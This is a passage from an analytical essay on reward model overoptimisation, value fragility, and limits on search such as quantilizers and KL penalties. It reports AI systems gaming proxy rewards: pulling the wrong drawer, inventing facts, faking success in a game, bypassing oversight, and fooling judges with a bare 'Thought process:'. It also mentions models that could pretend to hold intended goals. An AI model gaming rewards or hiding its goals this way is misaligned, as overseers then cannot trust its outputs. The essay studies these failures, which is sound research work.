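Anyone who measured true success in that experiment would have noticed the failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one that is harder to notice. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Before training, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and pulled the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it on scores from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Correct openings rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.9. When they trained the same robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, correct openings rose by 13.9 points and wrong ones by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong openings from 8.3% to 24.2%.

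Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who watched only the success rate would still have been satisfied with it. It would also have passed the usual accuracy check, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts hardly affected that figure because they made up only about a sixth of the failures.

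Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula behind the trick answer. Training multiplies each outcome's original probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$. The table below applies this formula to the robot's starting rates, using invented scores of 0.5 for every correct opening, 0.45 for every wrong drawer and 0.1 for every other failure.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
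|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Wrong openings more than double at first, even though they never score as high as correct ones. Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores better than whatever it replaces, and wrong openings mostly replace attempts in which the robot achieves nothing. Stronger optimisation then removes the wrong openings, because the right drawer scores slightly higher. If the scores for the two drawers were swapped, the robot would pull the wrong drawer 91% of the time in the last row. Such a swap is plausible, because in a second version of the experiment, which started from a robot with earlier training, a success outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 37% of the time.

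Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. Training raised the rate from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement, and the other two showed no such increase.

The researchers could repair the reward without human labels. They redrew each video with every object the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, then scored the redrawn video. After this change, pulling the wrong drawer received no reward. The repair worked because the researchers knew what kind of mistake they wanted to exclude.

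### Overoptimising a reward model

A reward model replaces the picture of the desired outcome with a record of which outcomes people preferred. It is meant to rank outcomes as a person would, so the relevant similarity is between its rankings and a person's.

Measuring how well this agreement holds up under optimisation would normally require a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, treating its "gold" score as the true value. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised language models against these proxies.

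They measured optimisation by how far the language model's answers had moved from its original ones. The measure is $d = \sqrt{KL}$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL$, compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each answer. When the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

When they used reinforcement learning, it followed

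$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts this. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the other formula, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

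The researchers chose the first formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. The extrapolation is smaller than the search sizes suggest, because $d$ grows very slowly with the number of answers. Comparing sixty times as many answers raised $d$ by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on ordinary test data withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If that holds, testing a trained reward model is more informative than the spiked function of Cross and colleagues would suggest, at least for searches of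 this size.

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well too.

The gold score is itself only a stand-in. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters can prefer an answer that merely appears to be what they want, and that the experiment leaves out this second source of error. They mention an earlier, real case similar to the wax figure on the pavement, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

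### How much optimisation the data can support

The newest work asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a model in which true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and independent of one another. People have made $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given question. Starting from a policy that knows nothing about true value, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

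$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from that starting policy.

The second limit comes from the problem of considered futures. In this model, the comparisons give no information about an answer that appears in none of them, so its expected value remains the average. Additional optimisation therefore stops helping once $K$ is about as large as $\log(pM)$. For best-of-$N$ selection, $K$ is roughly $\log N - 1$, so the useful number of options grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Extra data also helps little. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

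Real reward models generalise to answers that nobody has compared, so the assumption of independence is too pessimistic. The law still fitted an experiment in which they generalised. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. With their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score across amounts of data, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Because $\log M$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%, the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

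### When the average hides the failure

True performance does not always collapse after its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models and used two larger reward models to provide a gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the trained score was not matched in the gold score, compared with only 7% early in one run. The gold score levelled off and fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On ordinary questions, the trained models ended up better than they began, which is close to what the hopeful commenter in 2012 expected.

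The results were different on questions aimed at particular faults. The researchers asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. One family of reward models tended to reward confident detail, and language models trained against it invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. Another family rewarded appearing diligent. Models trained against that one invented much less, but they often answered ordinary factual questions with advice on how to look up the answer. One of them answered 35% of such questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards. The questions used to calculate the gold score rarely contained false premises or lacked an answer, so invented facts would have had little effect on the average.

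True performance fell further in some other experiments. Developers sometimes replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Like the mock-legal wish for the Outcome Pump, a rubric has one clause for each thing its writer thought of. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge mark its answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then declined by a few points, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Leaving out a random half or so of the criteria at each step reduced that fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. The stronger judge also makes mistakes. A constant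 bias could not make the two scores move in opposite directions, but errors that changed as the answers changed could account for part of the gap.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a legal reasoning model against a proxy reward made its answers look more like a lawyer's but less accurate. The answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Optimising a prompt can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a case in which a revised prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

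The same paper cautions that optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true performance rise and then fall. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true performance can also keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Model size may also matter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less, but still did so.

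All these searches were small compared with the one in the argument. The largest best-of-$n$ search compared 60,000 texts. The robots moved drawers, cubes and nuts, and the language models could only write answers to questions, so even when the reward failed completely, the worst result was an untouched nut or a false answer. The experiments are good evidence that optimisers find errors in learned scores, including errors that ordinary tests miss, but they cannot show how bad the errors would be in a search that covered whole futures.

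### Routes the designers had not considered

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. In one, a system playing a video game sought out a hallucinogenic drug in the game and used it to fake success. In another, a system bypassed human oversight while learning to handle physical objects.

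Some of the surprises were welcome. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the professional Lee Sedol in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, using a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake. AlphaGo won, and people have since adopted the idea in their own play. AlphaGo's designers had not considered the move, just as the game's designers had not considered the drug. But winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, so even a strange move was good by their own judgement if it raised the chance of winning.

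Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common either kind of surprise is. But it does show that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject an outcome. A rule that gave a low rank to every outcome nobody had imagined, as someone proposed in the 2012 thread, would have excluded AlphaGo's move along with the drug.

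## Whether values learned from data escape the argument

People wrote many of the failed goals in the earlier examples by hand. They pictured some outcomes, picked a feature such as distance from a building, and left out nearly everything else they cared about. A model that learns from a very large number of human judgements may pick up concerns that nobody thought to list. The hopeful commenter in 2012 had this kind of learned function in mind. If learned functions come close enough to what people want, developers can avoid the mistake that the argument describes.

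### One missing value

Yudkowsky stated the opposing view in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He would welcome a future of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he regards this openness as a human value too, and thinks such a future will come about only if something acts on that value.

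Yudkowsky's examples are minds that lack just one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that gives no weight to conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether this last mind is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that only some blows would do this.

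Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, though many readers will expect it to. In his view, an optimiser needs to explore only while exploring improves its results, and after that it can endlessly repeat the best thing it has found. He attributes the human wish for novelty for its own sake to the particular way people evolved.

*In Praise of Boredom*, which he published the same month, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities the future most needs, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of its expected value. He also says that if an alien species had evolved just these three, people might want to be friends with it. So even on his view, a mind could differ from people in many ways without making the future worthless.

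### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

The best-known reply is in Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero, so they imply little about the smaller errors she expects from a system that learns to imitate something from a lot of data.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a good future needs ten things, its true value is the product of their amounts, and the optimiser has a fixed stock of resources to divide among them. The specification has the same form but gives the first thing a weight of $w$ instead of 1:

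$$f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10}, \qquad g = x_1^{\,w}\, x_2 \cdots x_{10}.$$

The best division is an equal one. The optimiser instead gives the first thing a share of $w/(9+w)$ and divides the rest equally.

| Weight on the first thing | Share of the best attainable value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0 | 0% |

In this calculation, leaving one thing out destroys all the value, as in Yudkowsky's examples, but giving it half its proper weight destroys only about a sixth. The optimiser always finds the maximum, so it is as strong as it could be.

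Grace uses the human face as her example. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, so faces could be called fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. But models that learn faces from photographs almost never make such mistakes. Grace shows eight computer-generated faces that she did not select, and all of them look normal. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

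She also argues that safety can't require a perfect match. People would probably still differ in their values after long reflection, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went, so "human values" are a range. Letting an AI with values in that range make decisions would be no worse, in expectation, than letting other people make them. Incentives can keep agents with a wider range of values in line, as they do with most evil people, though that range is probably narrower for more capable agents. On this view, safety depends on how far a learned goal is from a person's own values, and nobody knows how close it must be.

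Grace sees two reasons why the distance might be large. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned function won't fit perfectly. Training might also produce a system that has quite different goals and pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. If developers can avoid this second problem, she expects the distance to be very small, because people seem to learn their values from examples too, and developers can give a model more data. She can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. Her candidates include an AI that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, and one that takes people's inaction as a wish to keep everything as it is and so suppresses every attempt at improvement. The second seems bad enough to count as catastrophic, but it isn't clear that the difference is slight.

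Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk. But on fragility, at least, Grace has found a gap, because examples of missing values don't show that small errors are disastrous.

Her reply also has a gap, because whether a difference is small depends on how it is measured. In the table, a change of weight does little harm because the formula otherwise scores every future correctly. Accepting the wax figure on the pavement is a different kind of mistake, since a score may give the mother's safety exactly the right weight and still be wrong about what counts as the mother. Such a score could match the user's judgement of every rescue they have seen or imagined, and so look very close to what they want.

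### Producing a face and judging one

Critics of the face analogy replied that producing typical faces is a different task from judging which of many images is the most face-like. An AI that chooses plans by their value has to do something like this judging. One critic would be impressed only when the image a system rates as most face-like looks human.

The website Grace used makes its faces with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. A visitor to the site sees a random sample of the generator's images, which nobody has searched for the highest score.

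Suppose one generated face in a thousand is green goo, and a judge rates goo slightly above any real face. Someone who looks at eight faces has a 99.2% chance of seeing no goo. But picking the highest-rated of 10,000 faces will almost certainly produce goo, for the same reason that a large search found the one-in-a-million bad future.

Part of the disagreement was about what "the most face-like image" means. A generator's most probable face looks ordinary, but the most probable output may not be the best one. According to one participant, the most probable essay is a single word, or one word repeated if one corrects for length. The relevant image is instead the one a classifier scores highest, and the fooling images described in the previous section show that such an image can be meaningless.

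Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody makes good images by maximising a classifier's score alone. Successful image generators combine a model of what images are usually like with a second model that scores how well an image fits a request. An AI could plan the same way, using one model of how the world is likely to go and another that scores the results. The defenders expected that developers could improve the two models together. They also doubted that an AI's goal has to withstand an arbitrarily strong search.

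The combination works by accepting a lower score in exchange for a more typical image. With faces, the score drops only a little because the training images include so many of them. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard or impossible to guide to a face that wasn't nightmarish. The critic thought most good futures would be as unlike the present as faces are unlike that generator's training images, so a planner that kept to the familiar would miss them. Nobody in the exchange reported trying the experiment.

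The training of the two networks supports both sides to some extent. During training, the generator is an optimiser and the discriminator's score is its specification. Developers keep the generator from ending up with static by repeatedly retraining the discriminator on the generator's latest images alongside real photographs. Another participant predicted that the faces would turn strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. So the faces are good evidence that an imperfect learned specification can guide an optimiser well as long as something keeps correcting it. Developers can easily make those corrections for faces with a stock of photographs, but they have no such stock for futures that nobody has lived through.

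### Language models as judges of outcomes

Language models made the objection more concrete, because people can ask them whether an outcome is good. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes three achievements that are easy to confuse. An AI might understand human values without anyone being able to use that understanding, since it might lie or stay silent. It might provide a value function, meaning that people can ask about any outcome and get an answer they can use. Or it might care about human values, meaning that it acts to promote them.

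Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to treat the value function as a hard problem in its own right. In 2016, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares compared a misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. The first explanation Soares gave for the flood was that Mickey's instructions left out many things he cared about.

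By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded, and was willing to bet, that people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an average person. He thought an average person was a fair standard because, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish leaves out judgements that the user's own brain contains. On his reading, the complexity of value shows that developers must have an AI learn values instead of writing them down, but it is little evidence of how hard the rest of the problem is.

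This deals with much of the Outcome Pump story. Given plain descriptions of the futures in the burning-building table, a current language model would very probably rank the fireman's rescue first, the desert island somewhere in between, and the explosion near the bottom, without anyone having to write a clause about desert islands or gas mains.

Yudkowsky added his note to the story in May 2024 because people were citing the story as proof that he had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He says the complexity of value matters because of what developers would have to get a superintelligence to want. Barnett had opened his post by warning readers that he was not attributing that mistaken expectation to MIRI, so the note doesn't answer him directly. His claim was about whether people can obtain a usable function, which is a separate question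 from what a superintelligence can predict or what it wants.

Yudkowsky has another reason for thinking that good goals are harder to obtain than good beliefs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes his remark that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits a limited range of test cases but goes wrong on a wider range. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, whereas an AI with strange goals can be an excellent chemist. Critics answered that training can supply this correction, because developers decide what to reward and can penalise bad behaviour as firmly as false statements. That holds for the cases on which developers give feedback, but the dispute is about the other cases.

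The argument about imagined futures assumes an optimiser that follows its specification perfectly. The question here is therefore whether a very strong optimiser could safely use an AI's answers as its specification, regardless of whether the AI would care about those answers.

Barnett's evidence leaves open whether values learned from data escape the argument. People have tested language models mostly on outcomes they thought to ask about, so the evidence of agreement is mostly limited to those outcomes.

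The other reason is that a language model scores a description, while true value depends on the future itself. If a description of the rescue doesn't mention that the neighbours burned to death, the model can't mark the future down for it. Asking for fuller descriptions would not remove the problem, because an optimiser that selects plans by their scores will favour those whose faults are hard to describe or easy to overlook. Even with careful human readers in place of the model, the optimiser might win approval with a Potemkin village, a sham built to impress visitors, because a convincing sham may be easier to produce than what the readers asked for.

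Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He has a strong case for an AI that proposes the sorts of plans a capable assistant would, since people already rely on human judgement to assess one another's plans. It is doubtful that human judgement is good enough when one plan is selected from an enormous number of candidates on the basis of the judge's approval.

### The same argument applied to people

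Carlsmith asks what the fragility claim implies about human beings. He thinks its best formal support is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which suggests that if two sets of values agree only on familiar cases, the best possible future according to one is worth no more than a random arrangement of matter according to the other. This reasoning isn't specific to machines, and it applies however slightly the two sets of values differ.

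People's values differ at least a little, so on this reasoning they would ruin the future for one another. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences that have no contact with reality. Yudkowsky's essay uses both as examples of futures that have lost all value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might disagree just as much about the future. Carlsmith extends the reasoning until a person can't trust even their own future self, because something as minor as a documentary or indigestion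 may have slightly changed their values.

One reply is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* treats differences between people's values as a reason for concern about AI, and quotes Carlsmith's passage on the two kinds of utilitarian.

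Carlsmith thinks that a great many other people's ideal futures would be far better than that of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. So at least one assumption behind the pessimistic story needs changing, or some fact about people must make its conclusion less severe. He suggests that if differences between people turn out not to be disastrous under strong optimisation, that would be a clue about how much small differences matter in AIs.

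He also thinks that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power over the future. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from imposing their own. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough, because several AIs with worthless goals could divide the world between them and leave nothing for anyone else. Some of the power must also be held by agents with good values.

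How far this supports Grace depends on how people's differences compare with a model's errors. Two people who disagree about the importance of novelty usually agree about what a rescue is, and neither would accept the wax figure. Their disagreement resembles a change of weight in the earlier table, though someone who gives novelty no weight would belong in its last row. A learned score can also be wrong about what counts as a rescue, so it could fail even if people's ideal futures turned out to be good by one another's standards. Nobody has seen what happens when one person's values guide an extreme search, so Carlsmith's optimism about people is still untested.

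### What kinds of errors training leaves

Cross and colleagues proved that a specification can pass a very strict test and still have a thin spike at the worst future, but they doubted that training would naturally produce one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the errors it does produce.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When following a rule conflicted with achieving a better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A follow-up found that most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse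 their advice. The researchers traced these biases to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Everyday dilemmas from an internet forum produced the same biases, so the biases aren't limited to exotic subjects. A verdict that changes with the wording can't depend only on how good the outcome is. This is a nuisance for someone seeking advice, but an optimiser that can also choose the words can use it to raise the score without improving the future.

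*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues, describes a more extreme failure. Developers often use a language model as a judge, which compares an answer with a correct one and gives a verdict that serves as a reward in training. In one training run, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. The researchers found that various judges, including leading commercial models, would sometimes accept such phrases, or even a lone colon. No human marker would make this mistake, and few people would think to test for it. The researchers trained a much more robust judge by adding answers cut off after the opening, labelled as wrong, to its training data, but this fixed a fault they already knew about.

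The reward models in the previous section mostly had broader faults, such as rewarding confident detail and the appearance of diligence, as Wang and colleagues found. On ordinary questions, the damage from training against such models often looked more like Grace's small error than the loss of all value that Yudkowsky describes.

These faults are all broad, unlike the isolated spike in the proof. A preference for confident detail slightly changes the scores of a very large number of answers. Testers can find such a tendency by comparing answers that differ in only one respect. The tendency also helps the optimiser, because each small step in the wrong direction raises the score slightly. An optimiser that improves its answers gradually would probably miss an isolated spike, because scores don't rise steadily towards it.

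Smooth errors are therefore harmless if they stay small over everything the optimiser can reach, but they may not. For example, a slight bias in favour of confident detail causes little error among ordinary answers, but the error can grow as the optimiser moves towards answers with far more confident detail than anyone in the training data wrote. Current evidence gives some reason to think that training rarely produces isolated spikes, though ordinary tests would seldom reveal them. There is much less evidence that smooth errors stop growing.

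### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would give an optimiser the goal of finding the plans that a language model rates highest. The plans would be detailed, for example plans for running a city, with their consequences spelled out. The search would be repeated at increasing sizes. People who hadn't seen the ratings would then examine the winning plans, with enough time and expert help to uncover anything the descriptions left out. If Grace and Barnett are right, the winning plans should keep improving or level off at a high standard as the search grows. If value is fragile in the way Yudkowsky suggests, they should eventually get worse. A small search could not settle the matter, because some harmful errors show up only in large ones.

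The test should include subjects that are missing from the training data. The critic's proposed face experiment would be an easy start. Developers could train an image generator without faces, guide it with a separate model that recognises them, and see what it produces. The result would not necessarily apply to values, but it would show whether combining a model of typical images with a score can produce good results for subjects outside the generator's training data.

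To separate Carlsmith's question from Grace's, researchers would need to compare people. They could train two models on separate halves of one person's judgements, and a third on another person's. They would then search hard for the plans that the first model rates highest, and have the other two models and both people assess them. If the first person rejects those plans, the model failed to learn that person's values. If the first person is happy with them but the other finds them terrible, human values are fragile with respect to one another. The second model might share the first one's mistakes, so a high rating from it would be weaker evidence than the first person's own approval.

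Any such test needs people who can recognise a bad plan. They probably can if the plan is for a city and they have enough time. But a search through whole futures might select one that people would approve of however long they studied it, and still regret once they lived in it.

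## Limiting the search or penalising unfamiliar futures

If people can't always recognise a bad plan, developers could instead keep the optimiser close to plans that people already understand. The specification would still contain errors, but the optimiser would rarely reach the futures where those errors do the most damage.

### Ranking the unimagined low

A participant in the thread under *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI* proposed the simplest version, giving a low rank to "everything that I can't imagine", but admitted that this would limit the range of futures quite a bit. Taken literally, the rule excludes every future, because nobody has imagined even one in full. It has to mean that a future ranks low if it is too unlike the ones considered, and someone then has to say how unlike them each future is.

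Let $d(x)$ be the distance from a future $x$ to the nearest considered future, and let the optimiser maximise

$$g(x) - \lambda\, d(x).$$

The penalty is guaranteed to work if $g$ equals $f$ on every considered future and neither function changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance. The specification can then overrate $x$ by at most $2K\,d(x)$, so with $\lambda = 2K$ the penalised score never exceeds true value. On the considered futures the penalty is zero, so the penalised score equals true value. The future with the highest penalised score is therefore at least as good as the best one the person considered, however large the search.

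It is difficult to find a measure of distance for which this holds. A future in which the mother is asleep on the pavement is physically almost identical to one in which she is dead there, but their true values are far apart. To separate them, the measure has to register whether she is breathing. It also has to register everything else that matters, including anything the person forgot to specify. If it misses something, the optimiser can find a high-scoring future that the measure wrongly counts as familiar. The wax figure in the blue coat matches the user's picture exactly, so a measure based on the picture gives it a distance of zero. The measure is in effect a second specification, and the person has checked it on the same few futures as the first.

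Detecting unfamiliar futures is easier than telling good futures from bad ones. If the detector mistakes a familiar future for a strange one, the only harm is that the optimiser may miss something good.

The rule's main drawback, even when the measure is right, is that it can miss good futures. Suppose $K = 1$, the best considered future is worth 6, and a future at distance 3 is correctly scored at 9. Its penalised score is $9 - 2 \times 3 = 3$, so the optimiser chooses the future worth 6. Someone applying the rule in 1800 might have ranked a world with anaesthetics and antibiotics below a slightly better-run version of their own.

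### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer treats an action as familiar if some trusted source, such as a competent person, would take it reasonably often, so it needs no measure of distance between futures. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer for the same task might take the trades that people ordinarily make, rank them by expected profit, and pick one at random from the top 1%.

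Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the mathematics. Let $D(a)$ be the chance that the trusted source takes action $a$, and let $q$ be the fraction of top-scoring actions that the quantilizer chooses from. It takes each action in that fraction with probability $D(a)/q$ and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary gets part of its share.) No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm from an action, and harm is never negative, then

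$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\, c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of ordinary behaviour}.$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on which actions are harmful or on how the score misjudges them. Suppose ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of $10^{-6}$, on a scale where the worst possible harm is 1. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $10^{-4}$. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the limit is 1, which is no help because harm can't exceed 1 on this scale.

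The Outcome Pump shows both cases. Using the invented numbers from the first section, a rescue would have happened in one case out of ten and the explosion in one out of 10,000. In the remaining cases the mother stays inside. A pump that picked at random from the top fraction $q$ of these cases, ranked by distance, would give these results:

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of rescue | Chance of explosion |
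|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% |

With $q = 0.1$ the user almost certainly gets the rescue, even though the specification ranks the explosion higher. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, although nobody has inspected the apples. Picking less selectively is similar to searching through fewer worlds, which Stuart Armstrong advised in his writing on siren worlds.

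The guarantee requires that whatever the score leaves out is mostly harm. Carey splits true value into the score and a hidden part. If the hidden part has an upper limit, no strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable $q$. If hidden benefits have no limit, the guarantee disappears, since large hidden benefits may be offsetting large hidden harms in ordinary behaviour. Suppose half of ordinary actions bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that happened to keep the harmful half would lose 1,000 every time. If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour unchanged keeps any guarantee.

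Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with misleading scores. A car that had to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right, and a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, a player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of recorded attempts and did better than a maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with a program that copied all the recordings, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from a limited number of recordings and only approximated a true quantilizer, so these results are weak evidence for or against the method.

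The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the limits multiply. Even with $q = 0.5$, which is hardly selective, a particular sequence of 20 steps can become up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely as before. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then it needs a trusted source of such plans.

The guarantee limits good actions as well as bad ones. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one in ten million chance of picking it. Making the cure likely would require a $q$ of about one in a billion, and the limit on harm would then be useful only if ordinary plans were almost never disastrous. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that a skilled person already does fairly well and that need only modest improvement.

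### Penalties for departing from ordinary behaviour

Chatbot developers usually apply a softer limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty from the trick-answer example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without this penalty, a model maximising the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

Limiting this divergence protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to a 10% chance, and changing nothing else, produces a divergence of about 1.06. Picking the best of seven answers produces slightly more, about 1.09, but makes a one-in-a-million outcome at most seven times as likely. So a limit that allows this mild search also allows a policy that brings about a freak outcome one time in ten. Such a policy raises the expected score if the outcome scores high enough, and some outcomes will when errors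 are heavy-tailed.

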